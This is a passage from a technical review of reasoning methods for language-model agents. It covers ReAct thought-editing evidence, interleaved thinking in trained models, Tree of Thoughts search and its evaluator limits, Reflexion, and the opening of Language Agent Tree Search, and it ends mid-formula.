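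### Whether thoughts determine actions

Even if thoughts raise an agent's score, it doesn't follow that a particular thought led to a particular action. A direct test would stop the agent after it has written a thought $r$, replace the thought with a different one, $r'$, and compare

$$\pi(a \mid c_t, r) \quad \text{with} \quad \pi(a \mid c_t, r')$$

for the same context $c_t$. If the two probabilities are equal for every action $a$, the thought had no influence at that step. Yao and colleagues came close to this when they edited an agent's thoughts, but only in a single demonstration. The prompt-variation study changes the examples before the run, so it provides only indirect evidence.

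Bhambri and colleagues found that in ALFWorld, the command immediately after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku. They conclude that the models cannot put their thoughts into practice. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models give invalid commands when they write no thoughts. An invalid command may also be an attempt to follow the thought in the wrong syntax, which seems likely for Haiku.

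Bhambri and colleagues also reversed the order of the sentences inside each thought, so that "take the bottle" came before "I have found it". GPT-3.5-Turbo and both versions of GPT-4 gained between one and seven points, while Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct lost about seven and eight. The researchers took the small changes as a sign that the models ignore their thoughts. However, the reversed thoughts contain the same information, so an agent that read them carefully would also score about the same, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

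Two further conditions are more informative. In one, the examples included two failed commands. In the other, each failure came with a thought explaining it, for instance that nothing happened because the agent was not holding the bottle. Adding the explanations lowered every model's score, from 60% to 36.6% for the newer GPT-4 and from 53.3% to 30% for Claude, with smaller losses for the two versions of GPT-3.5. Claude scored 56.6% with the original thoughts but only 30% with either the placebo or the explanations, although all three prompts used the same format. This suggests that the content of a thought affects what the agent does.

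### From prompt to training

Yao and colleagues mostly prompted models to alternate between thoughts and actions, and fine-tuned only smaller models to do so. Developers have since trained larger models to alternate as well.

The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2026) trained its M2 models to produce what it calls *interleaved thinking*. A run has the form

$$\tau = (r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2, \ldots, r_T, a_T, o_T)$$

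where $r_t$ is a stretch of reasoning, $a_t$ is the action that follows and $o_t$ is the tool's output. This is ReAct's dense format with different letters. The difference lies in where the behavior comes from, since the model's weights now do the work of the examples. MiniMax contrasts it with reasoning that comes in one block before the first action, which cannot take account of anything the tools return later.

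MiniMax trains the model in two stages. It first fine-tunes the model on interleaved trajectories, which it collects by sampling many runs and keeping those that score well. It then uses reinforcement learning, where each training example pairs the context at one step with the model's complete output at that step, including the reasoning and the tool call. Because the scaffold may have shortened or rewritten that context, the model learns to act on whatever history it receives.

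A run can contain thousands of actions, so a single reward at the end gives little indication of which steps helped. MiniMax therefore adds smaller rewards along the way for well-structured reasoning, and penalties for malformed tool calls and mixing languages. It also rewards finishing quickly.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, chose not to reward the reasoning itself. They trained small open models to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, running it and reading the output. In their reinforcement-learning stage, the model produces a thought $th_t$ and an action $a_t$, which the program compares with the action $a_t^*$ in a reference solution:

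$$r = \mathbb{1}_{\text{fmt}}(th_t, a_t) \cdot \frac{2M}{|a_t| + |a_t^*|}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the total length of the passages that the two actions share. If the model writes 100 characters of code, the reference has 140, and the two share 90, the reward is 180/240, or 0.75. The formula does not include the wording of the thought.

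The model samples four outputs for the same step, and each output's *advantage* measures how far its reward lies from the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_4)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_4)}$$

With rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the first output has an advantage of about 1.4 and the last about −1.4. Training then makes both the thought and the code in the first output more likely, so a thought is reinforced for the quality of the code that follows it. This should make thoughts useful for choosing actions, but the reward does not require a thought to describe the actual reason for an action. MiniMax's reward for well-structured reasoning does not obviously require this either.

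He and colleagues also trained the models to recover from errors. When they generated the fine-tuning data, their program either corrupted the code or returned a false error message, such as a timeout, in 10% of the steps that contained code. The next thought then had to deal with the problem.

For comparison, they trained a version without thinking. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, averaged over eight attempts per problem:

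| Benchmark | Trained without thinking (%) | Trained with thinking (%) | Reinforcement learning added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 28.6 |
| MATH500 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 84.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 64.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 28.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 |

Training with thinking raised scores by 12 points on average, and by 14 for a second model, Qwen3-4B. The gain was smallest on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other six benchmarks test mathematics. Reinforcement learning helped on most benchmarks but not on AMC 2023. Without any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored better without tools. Its score on MATH500 fell from 51.9% to 18.0% when He and colleagues prompted it to use them.

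The comparison does not isolate the effect of writing thoughts during the test. The thinking version was trained on much longer texts written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a far stronger model, so it had more to learn from. The other version also did some reasoning, because it wrote a short analysis before its code.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues varied how many tokens (the word fragments that models use to process text) the agent could spend on thinking at each step. Accuracy rose with the token limit and then leveled off, though it kept rising for longer on the harder benchmarks. When the limit was very low, the agent sometimes did worse than the version without thinking, apparently because its thoughts were shallow or cut short. So the amount of reasoning during the test does affect accuracy, at least on problems like these.

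One of their examples shows what can go wrong with a short analysis. The task is to find the weight of a pizza, given that two combinations of pizza and orange slices weigh the same and that a cup of slices weighs a quarter of a pound. The agent without thinking converted cups to pounds on only one side of the equation and got 9/10 of a pound instead of 9/5. It then checked the result by substituting it into the same faulty equation, so the two sides matched. The thinking agent set up the equation correctly, and its only mistake was a misspelled word in its code, which it fixed after reading the error message.

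### Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

In the original ReAct, earlier thoughts simply stay in the context. Reasoning models produce their reasoning separately from the rest of their output, which gives the scaffold a choice. MiniMax describes the two options as rules for updating the history $H_t$. If the scaffold keeps the reasoning, the rule is

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (r_t, a_t) \oplus o_t$$

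where $\oplus$ means appending to the history. If it deletes the reasoning, the rule becomes

$$H_{t+1}^{\text{drop}} = H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$$

Under the second rule, the model still reasons at every step but cannot read its earlier reasoning. Suppose a coding agent opens a settings file and concludes that the bug must be elsewhere. After deletion, the history still includes the agent's action and the file's contents, but not the conclusion. The agent has to reason about the file again and may reach a different conclusion.

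MiniMax keeps the reasoning in M2. It reports that this improved results across agent benchmarks, with the largest gains in web research and software engineering, but it gives no figures.

In tests by He and colleagues, keeping earlier reasoning improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, a relative gain of 16.3%. The relative gains were 11.6% on AMC 2023, 11.2% on GPQA-Diamond, 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 3.2% on MATH500. Some of these differences are smaller than the percentages suggest. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so with eight attempts at each, the improvement is ten more correct answers out of 240. The agreement between benchmarks is more convincing, because if keeping the reasoning made no difference, seven independent comparisons would all favor it only once in 128 times.

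Part of the gap could also come from how the model was trained. He and colleagues trained it on trajectories that included its earlier thoughts, so histories without them differ from its training data. The same concern applies to M2, though less strongly if its training included histories that the scaffold had already cut. A fairer comparison would train a second model from the start on histories without reasoning. The cause of the gap matters less to someone building a scaffold around an existing model, because the sensible choice is to keep the history in the form the model was trained on.

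An agent also cannot keep everything in a very long run, because the reasoning takes up space in the context. In its own tests of web research, MiniMax removes all of the model's replies and all tool results once they pass 30% of the maximum context, or about 58,000 of the 192,000 tokens M2 can read. The earlier reasoning therefore lasts only until then, even in the kind of task where MiniMax reports that it helps most.

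### Removing and adding thoughts in recent agents

Two further studies from 2026 changed how much an agent thinks without retraining the model, and they found effects in opposite directions.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In their scaffold, five "explorer" agents make notes on possible patterns. Five "definer" agents then read the notes and each write a Python program for the rule. The scaffold runs the programs on the example pairs and submits up to two answers from the programs that do best.

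Both kinds of agent have a tool called `think`, which records a piece of text and does nothing else. It is essentially a ReAct thought in the form of a tool call. When Moghe and Chin removed it from the definers, the share of puzzles solved fell from 57.50% (230 of 400) to 51.75% (207 of 400), a drop of 5.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.0). The cost per puzzle fell by 32%, from 25 to 17 cents.

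The definers could still write down some reasoning, because the tool for submitting a program has a field for it, and the explorers kept their scratchpads. The experiment therefore removed only one of several places where the agents could write out their reasoning, which may be why the loss was moderate. In a simpler setup, where the model had to answer in a single call, adding a field for reasoning before the answer raised accuracy from 15.5% to 30.0% and the cost from 0.2 to 0.4 cents per puzzle.

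Moghe and Chin point out that their test doesn't separate the benefit of a private scratchpad from that of writing more text. Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which models wrote rows of dots, suggests that length alone does little, though it used much older models and no tools. More importantly, Moghe and Chin tested DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in thinking turned off. The scratchpad may have partly replaced that ability, and a model that already reasons before each call might gain less from it.

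Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, studied agents that see a simulated home through a camera and move by commands such as "rotate right 15 degrees". They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with and without thinking before each action. Thinking helped the models describe what they saw and plan multi-step chores, but it lowered their success at two tasks that require precise movement: turning the camera until an object is exactly in the center, and walking to within a meter of an object already in view.

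Peng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning interferes with simple actions the model would otherwise perform intuitively, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that writing adds little when the difficulty is judging an angle or a distance from an image. A thought can then commit the agent to a wrong estimate without adding information. In the planning task, by contrast, the agent could travel to a place with a single command, so success depended mainly on choosing the right steps in the right order, which is easier to work out in words.

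A reasoning model can be good at precise movement. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, had the highest success rates of the 15 models on both movement tasks, with 64.2% at centering an object and 63.2% at walking to one. GPT-4o, which does not reason first, scored 7.5% and 50.0%. However, these models also differ in many other ways, and o4-mini, another reasoning model, scored only 35.4% at walking to an object. Given o3's results, the harm that Peng and colleagues found may be specific to the two models they tested.

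## Tree of Thoughts: searching over partial solutions

If a model follows a single line of reasoning and an early step rules out the solution, it cannot succeed unless it notices and starts again. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead kept several partial solutions at once, had the model score them, and continued only from the promising ones. Its first author, Shunyu Yao, had also led the work on ReAct.

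The original Tree of Thoughts method searches only over text. The program calls the model to write partial solutions and again to judge them, without using tools or acting in an environment. It can therefore go back to an earlier state by returning to the earlier text. Searching over real actions is harder because some of them, such as buying a product, can't be undone this way.

### Four decisions

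The method treats a problem as a tree. The root is the problem $x$, and each node below it is a *state*, which consists of the problem and the steps so far:

$$s = [x, z_1, \ldots, z_i]$$

Each $z$ is a thought, which in Tree of Thoughts means one step of the solution. ReAct uses the term more broadly, for any remark between actions.

Anyone applying the method must first decide how large each step, or "thought", should be. Yao and colleagues wanted thoughts small enough for the model to write several good, varied candidates, and large enough for it to judge whether a candidate is making progress. They used one equation per step for an arithmetic puzzle, one word for a crossword and a whole plan for a piece of writing.

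The second decision is how to generate candidates. For long thoughts such as plans, the program samples several times from the same prompt, because the results differ enough. Short thoughts sampled this way would often be identical, so the program asks the model to list different next steps in a single reply.

A *state evaluator*, which is another prompt to the same model, then scores the candidates. It can value each state separately, with a number or with a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible" that the program converts to a number. The model bases this value on a few trial continuations or on common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24). It can also compare all the candidates together and vote for the best one. Voting suits prose, where comparing two drafts is easier than grading one.

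The last decision is which search algorithm to run. *Breadth-first search* advances all surviving states together and keeps the best $b$ after each step:

```
states = [problem]
for t = 1 to T:
    candidates = every state in states, extended by each proposed thought
    score each candidate with the state evaluator
    states = the b candidates with the highest scores
return the answer written from the best state
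```

With a fixed limit $b$, this is the same as *beam search*, the name that most later papers use. *Depth-first search* follows the most promising candidate as far as it can:

```
search(state, t):
    if t > T: record the answer and return
    for each candidate next state, most promising first:
        if its score is above the threshold:
            search(candidate, t + 1)
```

When the inner call returns without a solution, the loop backtracks by moving on to the next candidate. If a candidate's score is too low, the program never explores anything below it, which is called *pruning*.

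*Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) independently proposed a similar method. In Long's system, GPT-3.5 fills in a few cells of a small Sudoku grid at a time, and an ordinary program checks the result against the rules. A controller goes back to the previous grid if the new one breaks a rule or if more than five continuations have failed. The system solved ten of ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of ten 4×4 puzzles and eight of ten 5×5 puzzles, while prompts with worked examples solved about half of the puzzles at the two larger sizes. The checker always identifies broken rules correctly, but it doesn't check whether a valid grid can still be completed. Long suspects that this made the search inefficient and caused the failure on a 4×4 puzzle.

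### A worked example: the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is a thought and replaces two numbers with one, so every solution takes three steps. Here are four possible first steps:

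| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

The equation 4 + 9 = 13 is correct, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. For example, 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39, and no other combination works either. If the evaluator labels this state "impossible", the search prunes it. From 4, 4 and 10, the search can reach 24 with 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24.

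The first two rows are the same solution, because doing the two subtractions in either order leaves 4 and 6. A search that doesn't check for duplicates uses two of its $b$ places for this one solution.

Yao and colleagues made one proposal call per state and three evaluation calls per candidate, and let the model decide how many next steps to propose. If we assume eight candidates per state, a search with breadth 5 needs the following calls:

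| Step | States expanded | Proposal calls | Candidates | Evaluation calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 88 | 264 |

One more call writes out the full expression, for a total of 276. With $k$ candidates per state and breadth $b$, the search makes $1 + 2b$ proposal calls and $3k(1 + 2b)$ evaluation calls, so breadth 1 would need 3 proposal calls and 72 evaluation calls. About 96% of the calls at breadth 5 evaluate states, though each of these calls can be short.

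### Results with GPT-4

Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that sorts 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve them. They tested GPT-4 on puzzles 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

| Method | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Direct answer, revised up to ten times | 27 |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33 |
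| Best of 100 chains | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 1 | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 74 |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step, for instance by opening with a sum like 4 + 9.

The "best of 100" rows count a game as solved if any of the 100 samples is right. Yao and colleagues treat this as an oracle because the method has to know which sample to pick. But in this game, a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24, so the 49% is achievable in practice. The 49% is therefore the fairest comparison with the 74%, and the gap between them is nearly four standard errors.

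The games also varied in difficulty for GPT-4. If every chain had a 4% chance of solving every game, 100 chains would solve about 98% of the games, rather than 49%. On roughly half of the games, each chain's chance must have been close to zero, so sampling more chains would have helped little.

With GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts solved only 19%. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose steps and GPT-3.5 judge them, it solved 64%. With the roles reversed, it solved 31%, so proposing good steps mattered more than judging them well. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about larger models, which, according to its subtitle, "excel in generation, not discrimination".

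A weak generator can still do well with enough attempts. *Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) used a version of GPT-3.5 to propose steps and GPT-4-Turbo to score them, on games from the same collection. At each point, the search continues, goes back or tries a new thought. It ran for up to an hour per game and solved 89.4% of the games.

Results also vary between implementations of the method. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a run of Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 that solved only 41% of 100 randomly chosen games. Those games should have been easier on average than games 901 to 1,000. A newer tree algorithm, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), solved 81% with 15,300 tokens.

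### Crosswords, creative writing and cost

The crossword test had 20 puzzles, each on a 5×5 grid. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search with up to 100 steps. Each step filled in one word without changing earlier letters. The search pruned a state if the model rated any remaining clue as impossible to fill.

| Method | Letters correct (%) | Words correct (%) | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
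| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| With the best visited state as output | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
| Without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

Backtracking accounts for most of the gain in correct words. Pruning also helped on average, but it discarded some correct solutions. For example, GPT-4 treated the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda", a mistake that would make an evaluator reject a correct grid. Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the search with pruning could not solve in 100 steps. It submitted only one of the four, because the program outputs the deepest state it reached.

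In the writing test, the model received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. The program sampled five plans, had the model vote five times for the best, then did the same with five passages based on the winning plan. GPT-4 rated the results 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for a single plan and passage and 6.19 for writing directly. In a blind comparison, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree-search passage in 41 cases and the single-plan passage in 21, and found 38 pairs about equal. However, having the model revise its direct answer scored 7.67, so tree search had no advantage over revision here.

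The method also added little on tasks GPT-4 already did well. In tests of 100 questions each, it raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts to answer.

With Tree of Thoughts, a Game of 24 puzzle took 5,500 generated tokens and cost $0.74, compared with 6,700 tokens and $0.47 for 100 chains of thought. At the prices implied by the other rows of the paper's cost table, the tokens listed for Tree of Thoughts would cost about $0.37, so the table probably understates how much text the model read. Writing a passage cost $0.32, compared with $0.07 for a single chain. Yao and colleagues estimate that the method can need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a single chain of thought.

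### Why the evaluator limits the search

Classical search algorithms also depend on good estimates. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that A\* is guaranteed to find the best solution only if it never overestimates the remaining cost. A language model's evaluations are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

Errors also accumulate over a long search. Suppose that at each step the evaluator keeps at least one solvable state with probability $q$, independently of the other steps. A solution then survives $T$ steps with probability $q^T$. With $q = 0.9$, this is 73% for the three steps of a Game of 24 but 35% for ten steps. The short search may be one reason the evaluator was not the main bottleneck in Yao and colleagues' puzzle.

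In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate an evaluator has to be for tree search to be useful. The tasks were turning questions into database queries and solving school mathematics problems with Python programs. They simulated evaluators of different quality by randomly inverting programs' true scores. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than *re-ranking*, which generates a few complete answers and picks the one with the highest score. Tree search did better only at around 90%.

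Real evaluators often fell short of this threshold. GPT-4-Turbo, the best one tested, chose the correct program from a pair about 76% of the time for database queries and 94% for mathematics. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the alternatives. Current models are probably more accurate evaluators, but the simulated threshold does not depend on which model is used.

Developers can also train a separate model as the evaluator. A *process reward model* scores whether each step is correct, while an *outcome-supervised value model* estimates the probability of reaching the right answer from the current state. Their scores can differ. For example, the equation 4 + 9 = 13 is a correct step, so a process reward model may score it highly, but an ideal value model would give it zero if the right answer can't be reached from there. Unlike both, an *outcome reward model* scores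 only finished solutions.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested both kinds of step evaluator with beam search on two seven-billion-parameter models. The search generated eight candidate next steps for each state it kept. They compared it with *repeated sampling*, which generates the same number of complete solutions independently. The table shows how many percentage points of *coverage* search gained or lost with DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one generated solution is correct.

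| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Search was better at every difficulty level with one solution but far behind with 32. The loss was generally larger on harder problems, where search is supposed to help. This happened even though search used more computation, generating eight times as many candidate steps as it kept.

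Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model to selection, meaning that at some step the evaluator discarded all the candidates that could still lead to the right answer. Generating more candidates per step did not fix this and sometimes lowered coverage, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong steps that happen to get a high score.

Coverage overstates how well repeated sampling works in practice, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. The result therefore matters most where a final check is easy to run, as with unit tests for code. Without such a check, the evaluator also has to choose the final answer, and its mistakes affect repeated sampling too.

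A more recent survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction. It reports that search often improves on a single chain by 10% to 40% where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but usually adds little to open-ended writing. When scores correlate only weakly with correctness, more search can lower accuracy, so the survey recommends re-ranking or a small vote instead. Better process reward models would help, but their training data is expensive to label, and automatic labeling has mostly been limited to narrow areas such as mathematics.

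### Branches that repeat each other

Tree search is useful only if the branches differ. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, sampled many continuations from the same partial solutions to GSM8K problems with Llama 3.1 8B. They converted each continuation into a vector that represents its meaning. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

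The more similar the continuations were, the fewer distinct answers they produced, with an average correlation of about −0.5. Exploring similar branches uses tokens without adding many new answers. High similarity alone doesn't prove that two continuations contain the same reasoning, though, because all solutions to a word problem share much of their vocabulary.

Huang and colleagues used this to decide how much of the tree to explore. If a state has $m$ candidate next steps with vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_m$, their average dissimilarity is

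$$\hat{U} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

For three candidates with pairwise similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, $\hat{U}$ is 0.03. The program rescales $\hat{U}$ across all current states. Where the rescaled value is low, it keeps only the two candidates with the best evaluator scores and generates two continuations from each instead of four.

The largest token saving was about 90%, for Qwen3-32B using *Monte Carlo tree search* on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. This method repeatedly plays out branches to the end and updates their scores. Tokens per problem fell from 134,500 to 14,100, and accuracy went from 88% to 89%. With ordinary beam search, the savings on Qwen3-32B and Llama were between 10% and 42%. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 never changed by more than two points, so the discarded branches had contributed very little to accuracy.

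### Reasoning models and the case for an explicit tree

Reasoning models do some of this searching inside a single chain. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model, lists backtracking and exploring alternatives among the techniques that non-reasoning models rarely use. A reasoning model generates a step, evaluates it and either continues or backtracks, all in one text. Its earlier attempts also stay in its context, whereas a branch of a tree normally has no access to the other branches.

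Training a model to reason this way has achieved much more than adding tree search to a model without such training. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with beam search and a process reward model solved 13% of the AIME 2024 problems, using about 72,000 tokens per problem. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% with a single chain. The two models differ in more than their search method, but the gap between them is far larger than any gain from search in those tests.

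The Game of 24 was still a challenge for reasoning models in mid-2025. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, gave three of them 25 easier and 25 harder games and forbade them to use code:

| Model | Easier games (%) | Harder games (%) | All games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 65 | 76 |
| o3 | 85 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 32 | 47 |

Gemini's average is close to the 74% that GPT-4 reached with Tree of Thoughts, but the games were different, and the models had to solve 25 of them in one reply. Current models are much more capable than these and would probably score higher.

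Their most common mistake was to declare a solvable game impossible, and after doing so once they were more likely to do it again. An explicit search can avoid this error by covering every case. Four numbers allow at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of operations, which an ordinary program can check in a fraction of a second. This is why Rahman and Mishra had to ban code. It also makes the game a weak argument for Tree of Thoughts, because a model that can run code doesn't need to judge partial solutions to this puzzle.

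An explicit tree still seems to help small models that have not learned to search on their own. In *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math solved 6% of Game of 24 puzzles with a chain of thought, while differently trained versions of it solved 24% to 31% with Tree of Thoughts.

There is less evidence that tree search helps strong reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that long chains can still get trapped in a wrong line of reasoning, and suggests majority voting or Monte Carlo tree search to address this. Voting raised the model's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%. This result supports running several long chains, but it is not evidence for scoring and pruning their intermediate steps.

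Both surveys by Wei and colleagues emphasize that tree search is also useful in training. Developers can run a compute-intensive search once, keep the solutions that a checker confirms, and fine-tune the model on them. The fine-tuned model can then answer with a single chain of reasoning, without searching.

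## Tree search and repeated attempts in live environments

A search over text can always go back to an earlier state, but an agent acting on a website often can't. An agent booking a hotel room can search, filter the results and open listings without changing anything that matters. But once it has paid for a room, deleting the payment from its context doesn't cancel the booking.

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, describe a website as a function $T$ that turns the current state and an action into the next state:

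$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

The state includes the site's database, but the agent sees only the current page. Trying a different action from $s_t$ therefore requires restoring the site to that state as well as restoring the agent's context $c_t$.

An agent can get back to $s_t$ by resetting the site and repeating its earlier actions. Koh and colleagues do this because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position or typed text. The method works on a private copy of a site that always responds the same way. A customer cannot reset a real booking site, and a room that was available may be booked by the time the agent has repeated its steps.

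Alternatively, the agent can predict the result of an action without taking it. RAP, a planning method from 2023, has the language model itself predict the next state. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) points out that this works only where the predictions are accurate. A model can predict that the payment button leads to a confirmation page, but it can't predict which hotels have rooms left.

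Where neither is possible, the agent can't go back. It can still compare its options before it acts, and it can sometimes repair a mistake with a further action, such as cancelling the room before the deadline.

### Starting over after a failure: Reflexion

The simplest way to go back is to start the whole task again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, have the agent write a critique of each failed attempt and read it during the next one. The model's weights stay the same:

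```
memory = empty
repeat:
    reset the environment
    trajectory = agent(task, memory)
    if the evaluator accepts the trajectory: stop
    critique = model(trajectory, result, memory)
    add critique to memory, keeping only the last few
```

In one ALFWorld game, a ReAct agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. After the attempt failed, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have looked for the lamp first. On its second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. This critique helped partly because it recorded the lamp's location, which is useful only if resetting the game returns everything to the same place.

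For ALFWorld, Reflexion used a simple rule as its evaluator, counting an attempt as a failure if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of the 134 games (97%) over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without critiques stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round and ended about 22 percentage points lower. Reflexion's 97% isn't comparable with ReAct's original 71%, which came from one attempt per game.

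On HotpotQA, the program compared each answer with the reference answer and reported to the agent whether it was right. ReAct with GPT-4 improved from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. An ordinary user doesn't have the reference answer, so this result measures how well the agent responds to correction and is weak evidence of how often it would be right by itself.

Programming is a better test of independent use because the agent can write its own unit tests. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the agent's tests. Of the solutions that passed those tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. The loop stops when the tests pass, so further attempts can't correct these wrong solutions.

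Reflexion also needs a failure signal to avoid changing solutions that already work. On 50 hard problems in the Rust programming language, GPT-4 scored 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. It scored 52% with critiques but no tests, and 60% with tests but no critiques. The researchers attribute the drop to 52% to the agent being unable to tell when its program was correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. The 68% and 52% scores each differ from the baseline by only four problems, which is weak evidence, though the explanation fits the MBPP results.

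An agent that knows its attempt failed may still not improve on the next one. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 WebShop shopping instructions and stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving. Its critiques of its own attempts were unhelpful, and they suspect that the task needed more varied search queries than the agent produced. The smaller model StarChat-beta scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion, so the method also depends on the model's ability to work out what went wrong.

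### Language Agent Tree Search

Starting over discards the good steps along with the bad ones. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), by Zhou and colleagues, can instead return to an intermediate step and try a different action. It applies Monte Carlo tree search to a ReAct agent. Each node of the tree holds the task and the actions and observations leading to that point, and LATS builds the tree by repeating six operations.

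It begins with *selection*. Starting at the root, the program moves to the child with the highest upper-confidence value until it reaches a node with no children. For a node $s$ with parent $p$, this value is

$$\text{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the node's current score, $N$ counts visits and $w$ sets how much the program favors exploration. The second term is large for nodes that the program has rarely visited. Suppose the agent has searched for hotels eight times from the same page. Six attempts filtered by price, with an average score of 0.7, and two filtered by breakfast, with an average of 0.5. With $w = 1$, the price filter gets 0.7 + 0.59 = 1.29 and the breakfast filter gets 0.5 + 1.02 = 1.52, so the program tries breakfast again despite its lower score.

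In the *expansion* step, the model proposes several next actions, usually five, and the environment executes each of them. *Evaluation* then gives each new node a score:

$$V(s) = \lambda \cdot \text{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{SC}(s)$$

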